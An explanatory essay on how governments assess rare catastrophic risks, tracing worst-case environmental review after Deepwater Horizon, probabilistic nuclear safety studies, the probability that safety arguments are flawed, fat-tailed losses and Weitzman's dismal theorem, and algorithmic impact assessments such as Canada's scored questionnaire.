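On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in nearly 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Its crew had been temporarily closing Macondo, an exploratory well, for the oil company BP. Oil flowed for 87 days, and government scientists later estimated the rate at 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day.

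The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, was in charge of offshore drilling. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) reconstructs how the agency had reviewed the well. The agency had used "tiering", in which broad early reviews cover the general issues and later reviews refer back to the early ones.

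| Date | Decision | Review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Five-year national leasing programme | Impact statement |
| April 2007 | Eleven lease sales in the western and central Gulf | Impact statement |
| October 2007 | Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo site | Shorter environmental assessment, which found no new significant impacts |
| 2009 onwards | BP's exploration plans and drilling permits | Categorical exclusion |

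A categorical exclusion covers a class of activity that an agency has already decided does not normally have significant effects. The agency writes no impact statement or assessment for such activity unless it finds extraordinary circumstances. For Macondo, officials checked the plans against the exclusion and looked at matters such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They did not analyse a blowout (an uncontrolled release from the well) because the reviews of the lease sales had already discussed oil spills. They also had little time, since the law allowed at most 30 days to review an exploration plan.

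Both of those earlier impact statements optimistically expected oil from a deepwater spill to degrade before it reached the shore and to have a "minimal" effect on the environment and wildlife. The agency based this on the frequency and size of spills since 1964, the distance from land, the warm water and the expected clean-up. The law professor Oliver Houck (2010) adds in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* that the statement on the Gulf sales predicted spills totalling between 400 and 21,000 barrels over the next 40 years. The Macondo well, at the actual rate of the blowout, would have spilled more than 21,000 barrels in about eight hours.

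The same agency had much better information. In an assessment of deepwater drilling published in 2000, it warned that stopping a blowout could take up to 120 days and recommended further research on the consequences. The officials who approved the assessment replied that an oil release on the seabed was very improbable and that none of the research was urgent enough to delay drilling.

BP had also supplied a worst-case projection that a blowout at the site could release up to 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the actual flow. While the environmental reviewers worked on the exclusion, a different office compared this figure with BP's spill response plan, in which the company said it could handle 300,000 barrels a day. The Council on Environmental Quality found that none of the response-plan information had reached the agency's environmental reviews or decision documents.

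### Whether a worst-case duty would have helped

Houck believes the 1986 repeal did real damage. He says the new rule's opening reference to "reasonably foreseeable" harms encouraged agencies to dismiss a major blowout because none had yet happened in American deep water. He says removing the words "worst case" also left citizens without a clear duty to enforce in court, and few such suits succeeded after 1989. He proposes restoring the phrase and dropping the foreseeability test for catastrophes.

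His diagnosis of the agency's reasoning is convincing, but the text of the 1986 rule did not require the agency to reason this way. The rule expressly covered improbable catastrophes supported by credible evidence. The agency had such evidence in its own assessment from 2000 and in the case of Ixtoc, a Mexican well in the Gulf that ran out of control for months in 1979. An official could therefore have described a major blowout in 2007 under the existing rule.

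Agencies had not complied much with the older rule either. Houck himself cites a 1980 review in which the Council found that impact statements hardly ever addressed it.

Two other laws required worst-case planning at the time of the accident. Under offshore drilling regulations, companies had to estimate the largest possible release, its duration and the time needed to drill a relief well. The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska, required plans for responding to a worst-case discharge. In the Gulf these duties had become a formality. The agency waived some of the requirements and supplied a short form on which companies certified that they could respond. BP's plan listed a wildlife expert who had died four years earlier, and other companies' applications discussed the effect of spills on walruses, which do not live in the Gulf.

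Houck would answer that these papers failed because hardly anybody saw them, whereas under NEPA a worst case would have gone to outside experts and, if necessary, a judge. A public estimate of 162,000 barrels a day would indeed have been hard to reconcile with "minimal" effects. If oil flowed at that rate for 120 days, as long as the agency thought a blowout might last, the total would be about 19 million barrels, some 900 times the highest total in the agency's forecast for the next 40 years. But somebody would have had to read the figure and object, and Houck concedes that environmental groups were paying little attention to drilling in the Gulf.

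The old rule would also have applied only to full impact statements. Macondo had no statement of its own because of the categorical exclusion, so any worst-case analysis would have appeared in 2007, when the agency was deciding on sales that covered a huge area and many possible wells.

The Council on Environmental Quality did not judge whether the agency's analyses had been adequate, partly because of the lawsuits to come. None of its seven recommendations was to bring back the worst-case rule, but it did recommend that environmental reviews analyse improbable but catastrophic spills. It also recommended that the agency reconsider its exclusions. The exclusion for exploratory drilling dated from 1986, when companies had drilled at least 330 wells in deep water. By 2010 they had drilled 3,754, many of them much deeper. The Council also supported abolishing the 30-day limit.

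A worst-case analysis in 2007 would probably not have stopped Lease Sale 206 or the well. The agency's successor later attached an analysis of a catastrophic spill to its impact statements for the Gulf and continued to sell leases there. But a worst-case analysis might have improved preparations for a spill. In 2000 the agency was considering a rule that would have made operators show that a rig was available to drill a relief well, and in 2010 engineers had to invent much of the equipment for capping Macondo while the oil was flowing. If a published worst case had led to better equipment beforehand, the spill could have ended weeks earlier, although the explosion would still have killed eleven people.

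### The rules after 2010

The sentence on improbable catastrophes remained in force for 15 years after the accident and survived a general rewrite of the Council's regulations in 2020. In November 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit said that the Council had never had the power to issue binding regulations, because NEPA did not grant it. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Carter's 1977 order telling the Council to issue regulations. The Council published the withdrawal of all its NEPA regulations in February 2025, effective in April, and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026.

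Agencies now have no government-wide rule for dealing with a possible catastrophe when they lack information. Each agency follows its own procedures, many of which changed in the summer of 2025, and can decide whether to keep something like the 1986 text. NEPA's test of reasonable foreseeability still applies, and since 2023 the act has also contained a provision that faintly resembles the 1978 rule. Under that provision, an agency deciding what level of review a project needs does not have to do new research unless the results are essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are not unreasonable.

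The courts are also less likely to fill the gap. In *Seven County* (2025), opponents of the planned Utah crude oil railway wanted the impact statement to cover the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of such separate projects. It required judges to defer to any agency choice about the depth and breadth of the analysis that falls within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

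Someone who sues over a catastrophe omitted from an impact assessment can still argue that the evidence makes it reasonably foreseeable. But an agency that explains why it considers the event too speculative now has a good chance of winning. Tsuda's proposal for stricter court review of harms beyond a project's own locality would move courts in the opposite direction.

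## The mathematics of rare catastrophes, 1975 to 2015

While the Council on Environmental Quality was asking agencies to describe catastrophes of unknown probability, nuclear engineers were trying to calculate such probabilities. If they had fully succeeded, nobody would have needed a special rule for worst cases. An assessor could have multiplied the size of each possible loss by its probability, added up the results to get the expected loss, and compared that with the project's benefits. This method works well for car accidents and house fires, but for the rarest and largest losses it depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check.

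### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but its experts did not think anyone could say how probable such an accident was. By 1972 the commission wanted a probability and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate one. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who met Rasmussen that March, agreed to the plan but wondered whether the commission dared to undertake it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

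Sixty people worked on the project over three years, and it cost about $4 million. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). It was the first large probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Such an assessment estimates the probability of an accident by combining the failure rates of a system's parts. No commercial reactor of the kind Rasmussen's team studied had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so the team could not count past accidents. But they did have records of how often pumps, pipes and valves failed and how often operators made mistakes.

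The team combined these records in two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and shows what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one such system and traces it back to possible causes.

Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling water flows through one valve, and either of two pumps can supply it. The fault tree for "no emergency water" has two branches, because the water stops if the valve sticks or if both pumps fail. Let the valve stick 2 times in 10,000 and each pump fail 1 time in 100.

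- The pump branch needs one pump *and* the other to fail. If the failures are independent, the engineer multiplies: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000.
- Either branch is enough to stop the water, so the engineer adds them: 2 in 10,000 + 1 in 10,000 = 3 in 10,000. (The chance of both branches failing at once is small enough to ignore.)

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the event tree gives a yearly probability of 1/1,000 × 3/10,000, or 3 in 10 million, for a broken pipe without emergency cooling. This calculation is possible even if nobody has seen such an accident.

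The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose they share a power cable, and one pump failure in ten is caused by the cable failing, which stops both pumps. The pump branch then has a probability of about 11 in 10,000, and the system fails more than four times as often as the engineer first thought. Adding a third pump on the same cable would hardly help, because a cable failure would stop it too. Engineers call a single fault that makes many systems fail together a common-cause failure.

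Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and expected most melts to kill nobody in the short term. The worst accident it calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. In its summary, the team compared nuclear accidents with other disasters and concluded that the hundred plants the United States expected to have by 1980 were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. This comparison counted only early deaths, although the team also estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million probability would cause 170 cancers a year for some decades.

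### The Lewis review

Rasmussen's team said its probabilities might be five times too high or too low. After much criticism, the NRC asked seven experts, including earlier critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and recommended that the NRC use it more. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the true uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. Lewis later said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group was not claiming Rasmussen had understated the risk itself.

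Their clearest example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000, and Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. They did not know how often one cause would disable all three, so they calculated two extremes. If the rods fail independently, the probability is 1 in a trillion. If 1 per cent of single failures disable all three rods, it is 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, and got 1 in a billion.

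An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. No evidence supports either average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate based on experience. During a test, engineers had found the whole shutdown system out of order at an American-designed reactor in Germany, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. The reviewers used this to derive a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000 each time a reactor needs to shut down, four to five times the figure in Rasmussen's study. Where such data did not exist, they wanted engineers to report only an upper and a lower bound, without a single estimate.

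The reviewers also objected that nobody can list every way a reactor might fail. Rasmussen's team had conceded that it could not prove its list complete, but thought it unlikely to have missed anything important. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little to the risk as the team believed. The team had also examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others, many of which lacked a device that cut one of the calculated risks by a factor of ten.

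The electricity industry disagreed about the size of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's report that drew on earlier work by the utilities' research institute, put Rasmussen's average risk at probably 12 times too high, with error bars 13 times too small. Although the report defended the study, its view of the error bars was fairly close to the reviewers'. A later article in Nuclear Technology, *WASH-1400* (1981), cites the institute's view that the uncertainty was perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

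In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said, in a sentence quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, coolant had slowly leaked out, and the operators had misread the situation and cut back the emergency water. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's research priorities did not reflect this. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the accident rescued the study. The accident showed that the method was good at finding weak points, but it could not confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000.

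Decades of operation could not settle whether Rasmussen's estimate, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year, was right. By 2015 American power reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt by then was about 18 per cent, so the record is compatible with the estimate, but also with a risk five or ten times higher. Japan's experience is harder to reconcile with independent failures. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency power supply at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 20,000 per year, all three would melt in the same year about once in 8 trillion years.

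### The chance that the argument is wrong

The Reactor Safety Study gave an uncertainty factor for each probability. Such a factor covers doubts about the numbers that go into a calculation, but not the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined that possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Their example was the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at very high energies. Some people feared that it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

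Suppose a safety report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. Strictly, this is its probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X | A). To get the actual risk, a reader also has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

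If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 when it is, the first term stays at about one in a billion and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the risk in the flawed case is instead 1 in 1,000, the value Ord and colleagues used in their example, the total is about one in a million. In both cases, lowering the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

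The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the estimated chance of a flood is 10 per cent, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed changes the total by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The formula does not rule out all small probabilities. The odds of winning a lottery can be one in many millions, and people can trust that figure because the mechanism is simple and has produced many draws.

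A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is not pessimistic for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though the arithmetic is easy and lives depend on it. Experts also make mistakes about physics. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had left out a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

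The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment is in error, partly because about one in ten articles in two leading journals contained flawed statistics. That estimate seems too harsh, since most of those flaws were rounding and copying errors that need not have changed any conclusion. But the paper also reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped write the safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

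Such a flaw went unnoticed for years at an earlier collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, physicists estimated the chance that it would create a form of "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet. They put it below 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, over a million times the estimated risk. When the collider had been running for five years, two researchers pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because no one would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed.

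Once they had corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to under one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the claim that experts overlook gaps in important arguments, but it also shows that a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) may be very small. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody has much idea what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider. They counted a disaster as at least 6.5 billion deaths and calculated that, if the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15 per cent to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They thought anyone who claimed a figure that low should give reasons for it.

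Critics might reply that, by this reasoning, nobody could prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so dropping one is no more likely to cause it than not dropping one, and the two risks cancel. This answer is persuasive for pencils but less so for a collider, where each side can claim that its own mechanism is the plausible one.

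The formula is easier to apply when a technology has an operating record. When Lewis's group wrote, the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a melt. By a standard statistical rule, this alone makes a melt rate above about 1 in 100 per year unlikely. If Rasmussen's argument had a 1 in 100 chance of being badly flawed, the total risk could then be as high as 1.5 in 10,000, three times his estimate. A new technology has no such record, so a reader's estimate of P(X | not A) is little more than what they believed before reading the report.

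Assessors can still reduce the chance of a flaw. They can have other people repeat the calculations, or assign one team to argue for danger and another for safety. They can also find separate arguments for the same conclusion, as the Large Hadron Collider's physicists did. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably carry an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have lodged in the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. Even neutral, lasting black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a million. But the arguments share some physics and some authors, so a common mistake could undermine them all.

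### Fat tails

Even a perfectly sound argument can produce a misleading average when losses have a fat tail, because extreme events then dominate it. The Pareto distribution, which the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes, makes this exact. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the probability that a loss is larger than x is

P(loss > x) = 1/xᵃ

The exponent *a* sets how fast large losses become rare. The probability of a loss at least ten times the minimum is 1 in 100 at *a* = 2 and 1 in 10 at *a* = 1. If *a* is above 1, the mean loss is a/(a − 1) times the minimum, and the worst 1 per cent of events account for 0.01^(1 − 1/a) of the expected loss. If *a* is 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

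| Exponent *a* | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 | 80% |

The typical loss is the same in the last two rows, but a change of 0.05 in the exponent nearly doubles the mean. Someone who looked only at ordinary events could not tell the two cases apart.

Past averages mislead for a related reason. Suppose a = 1.1 and an assessor has a complete record of fifty losses. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the record contains none of the worst 1 per cent of events. Such records average about 3.8, although the true mean is 11, so even an honest assessor who calculates correctly would underestimate the average loss. If the next loss is 400, a size reached or exceeded about 1 time in 730, a record that averaged 4 will average nearly 12. Before Macondo, regulators who based their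 forecasts on Gulf oil spills since 1964 were in much the same position.

More sophisticated statistics offer limited help. The assessor could estimate *a* from all fifty losses, but the estimate would typically be off by about 0.15 in either direction. It could be as high as 1.25, which implies a mean of 5, or as low as 0.95, which implies an infinite mean.

Writers also differ on how slowly a tail must shrink to count as fat. The economist Martin Weitzman used the term for any distribution whose tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential curve, including some in which the worst events matter only moderately. His main result concerned tails like Pareto's and gave a reason to expect them even where nobody has assumed them.

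### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra, guaranteed unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Consumption here means everything people live on, minus the damage from climate change. The answer measures how much the future risk should worry us. Economists had usually assumed that future growth follows a bell curve whose spread they know. Under that assumption, extreme outcomes are so improbable that leaving them out barely changes the answer.

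But nobody knows the spread, so analysts have to estimate it from limited data. A careful analyst allows for the possibility that it is larger than the data suggest, and averages over all the possible values. In the standard case, the result is Student's t, a curve that looks like a bell curve but has tails that shrink as a power of the loss, as Pareto's do. More data make the tails thinner, but never as thin as a bell curve's, because a finite record contains few or no catastrophes to learn from.

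The theorem's other ingredient is the value of an extra unit of consumption to people who have very little. In a formula economists commonly use, with a plausible assumption about how much people dislike risk, this value is inversely proportional to the square of their consumption. People who have lost 99 per cent of their consumption therefore value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do today. As the possible disaster gets larger, its probability falls as a power of its size, but the value of the extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth always outpaces the fall in probability eventually, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite.

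Weitzman did not claim that anyone should pay an infinite amount. He set a floor on consumption, below which people die, and tied it to the rate at which people trade money for safety. Estimates of the value of a statistical life, derived from such trades, are on the order of 100 times yearly consumption, which implies a floor at about 1 per cent of present consumption. Avoiding the end of civilisation would presumably be worth more, and a value of 1,000 times yearly consumption implies a floor at 0.1 per cent. Under the dismal theorem, as this value rises without limit, so does the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption.

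The expected value of the extra unit depends heavily on the floor, although nobody can observe which floor is right. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that consumption falls to the floor, and that otherwise it stays as it is today. With the floor at 1 per cent, the disaster adds 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 to the expected value, as much as the ordinary future does. With the floor at 0.1 per cent, the disaster adds 100, which makes the total about fifty times as large.

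The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

1. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. The scale of possible harm is uncertain, people learn about it from a finite amount of data, and their prior beliefs do not make very large values extremely improbable.
3. No known limit on the losses applies.

To argue that his theorem applies to climate change, Weitzman roughly averaged 22 scientific studies and added an allowance for gases that warming itself would release from frozen soils. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Later research has narrowed the range for the direct effect of carbon dioxide, which makes his figures look too high.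 He argued that the uncertainty itself should add to people's concern, and described the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle".

### The critics

The best-known critic was William Nordhaus, whose own models of climate policy relied on the usual methods. Nordhaus (2010), in a draft on "tail events", argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. He objected mainly to the assumption that the last unit of consumption has unlimited value. If societies valued it that way, they would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of a killer asteroid, and they plainly do not.

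This objection weakens the theorem as a description of how people behave, but less so as a guide to how they should decide, because societies may spend too little on protection from asteroids. Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's paper in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the details of the theorem.

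Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the same 2011 symposium that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending as much on prevention as a fat-tailed one, or more. He reasoned that the whole range of bad outcomes matters, not only the most extreme. He also pointed out that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and that a society can't spend most of its income on preventing each of them.

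Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in 2013. He thought objections to the fat tails and to the theorem's relevance for policy applied mainly to Weitzman's simplified model, which others could extend to meet them. He accepted the objection to the value of consumption near zero. But it left economists with the neglected question of how bad a society should consider a catastrophe to be, especially one that changes how many people exist.

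So the infinity does not hold up, and Weitzman never relied on it. The practical dispute is whether removing it makes the answer stable.

### Whether a limit on losses helps

The most natural way to remove the infinity is to recognize that losses are bounded, since even the worst disaster can't destroy more than everything. If every loss above a cap L in the Pareto distribution counts as exactly L, then at a = 0.5 the mean, which is infinite without the cap, becomes 2√L − 1.

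| Exponent *a* | Mean with cap 100 | Mean with cap 10,000 | Mean with cap 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 199 | 1,999 |

At a = 2 the cap hardly matters, so the critics are right that a bound settles the question. At a = 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold raises the mean about tenfold, so the expected loss depends mostly on the cap. At a = 1.1 the cap has a moderate effect.

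The reply that losses are bounded is therefore only as useful as the estimate of the bound. Losses from a ship or an oil well have a physical limit, and an insurer can write a limit into a policy. If everything could be lost, the assessor has to value the whole economy, or every human life and all future generations, and reasonable people will disagree about that value by a factor of a thousand or more. Weitzman accepted this distinction. He wrote that the only legitimate way out is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, and that such knowledge exists for most ordinary risks because they affect only a small part of what a society owns.

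### Official guidance on costs and benefits

American agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, following Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version calls for a formal analysis of probabilities when a rule's annual effects reach $1 billion. It describes worst-case analysis as usually inadequate because nobody can calculate an expected value from it, a position nearly the opposite of the 1978 rule on environmental statements.

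The office proposed a revision in 2023. In its comments on the draft, LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed a footnote that encouraged analysts to consider whether a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Agencies were to cover "important" and "likely" effects, and LawAI asked the office to make clear that these words include catastrophes of very low probability. It also noted that the draft contained little about irreversible harm, and that most of the advice on uncertain models, which was to consider several models, was in another footnote.

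Using several models helps with the problem that Lewis's group found with the control rods, since comparing two models would at least have revealed the huge gap between them. It helps less with argument failure if all the models share a theory.

The revision also changed how much a distant loss counts. Analysts convert future losses into present ones with a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse. The 2003 version used standard rates of 3 and 7 per cent, but let agencies try lower ones for effects on later generations. The final 2023 version used 2 per cent. Preventing a certain loss of $1 trillion in 200 years would justify spending about $1.3 million today at 7 per cent, $2.7 billion at 3 per cent and $19 billion at 2 per cent. LawAI suggested a rate of zero for irreversible losses, arguing that discounting assumes people can invest a resource and have more of it later,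 which is not true of an extinct species.

LawAI also praised British guidance, which includes the risk of a devastating event in its discount rate. This component represents the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out a policy's returns, so the likelier the catastrophe, the higher the rate and the less the future counts. That is the opposite of the caution LawAI wanted. The method is reasonable for assessing a new railway, whose benefits would end if civilisation collapsed, but it makes little sense for a policy meant to prevent the catastrophe.

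The 2023 version did not last. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and bring back the version of 2003.

### An assessment that reports one number

Suppose an agency assesses a project worth $50 million. Its experts find a 1 in a million chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 million and the project looks well worth doing. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts' argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of the accident is 1 in 10. The total probability rises to about 1 in 10,000, the expected loss rises to about $100 million, and the project should not go ahead. If the chance of the accident when the argument is flawed is 1 in 100 instead, the expected loss is about $11 million and the project is worthwhile again.

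The decision depends on the probability that the argument is wrong, which the assessment leaves out even if the agency calculated its $1 million correctly and an auditor confirmed every step. For this kind of loss, a single figure leaves out what a decision-maker most needs to know, so the assessment should also give the largest loss the experts consider possible, their reason for stopping there, and how likely a mistake would have to be to change the decision. In this example, if the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 when the argument is flawed, the decision changes once the argument has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong. Few experts could honestly claim to be more reliable than that about a system nobody has operated before.

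## Impact assessments for algorithms, 2016 to 2026

Lawmakers extended impact assessment to algorithms, meaning programs that turn data about people into scores, rankings or decisions. They mostly had in mind software like the kind a bank uses to decide who gets a loan. The bank makes thousands of similar decisions, and most of its mistakes are small and leave a trace in its records. Such software raises few of the problems that troubled the forecasters of reactor accidents.

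In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) traces impact assessments from NEPA to privacy, human rights, criminal sentencing and police technology, and then to automated decisions. Data protection law was an important step in this development.

### Article 35 and the AI Now proposal

The European Union (EU) adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people. One of the three such uses the article names is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

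Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) lists checking creditworthiness before approving a loan as a common use of automated decision-making. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. An organisation therefore has to justify using the data at all, whereas NEPA does not require an agency to justify its choice once it has studied the alternatives. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing. But the organisation does not have to publish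 the assessment, so outsiders have much less information than they do under NEPA.

AI Now, a research institute then at New York University, proposed a more public version in April 2018. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker wrote the proposal for government agencies, which were buying software for policing, welfare and schools. An agency would tell the public about each system before acquiring it, assess the system's effects on fairness and justice, and take comments. It would also give outside researchers ongoing access, since some biases appear only in use, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

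### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada turned the idea into a scored questionnaire. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments, not private companies. The directive covers software that replaces or assists an official's judgment. A department fills in the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch, and publishes the final result.

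The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Up to 55 of those points come from questions about data and up to 52 from questions about impact, such as how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The mitigation answers can earn up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting affected groups, keeping an audit trail and offering an appeal.

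The department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score only if the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of its maximum, which takes 62 points. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75, and Level IV above that.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53 per cent of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department scores 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it would have stayed at Level III.

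The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches requirements to each level. These are the main ones in the version of April 2023, parts of which the Board has since revised:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
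| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department can also meet the peer-review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the rule on human decisions at the two highest levels also applies to AI agents, so a department that deploys them needs a way to build in the rule.

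So in the example, a single point for mitigation determines whether a human must make the final decision. Any scheme with levels has sharp boundaries, and this one at least rewards departments for taking precautions. Two other features are harder to defend.

The instructions tell a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer the less the department knows about it. Under the high-seas treaty, by contrast, poorly understood effects are a reason to look more closely.

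The other is that the score adds everything up. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169, or 31 per cent. That puts it at Level II, where software can decide alone. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows that many mild answers can mask one very severe effect. This may rarely matter for decisions about benefits or permits, but it would make the score useless for screening for catastrophes.

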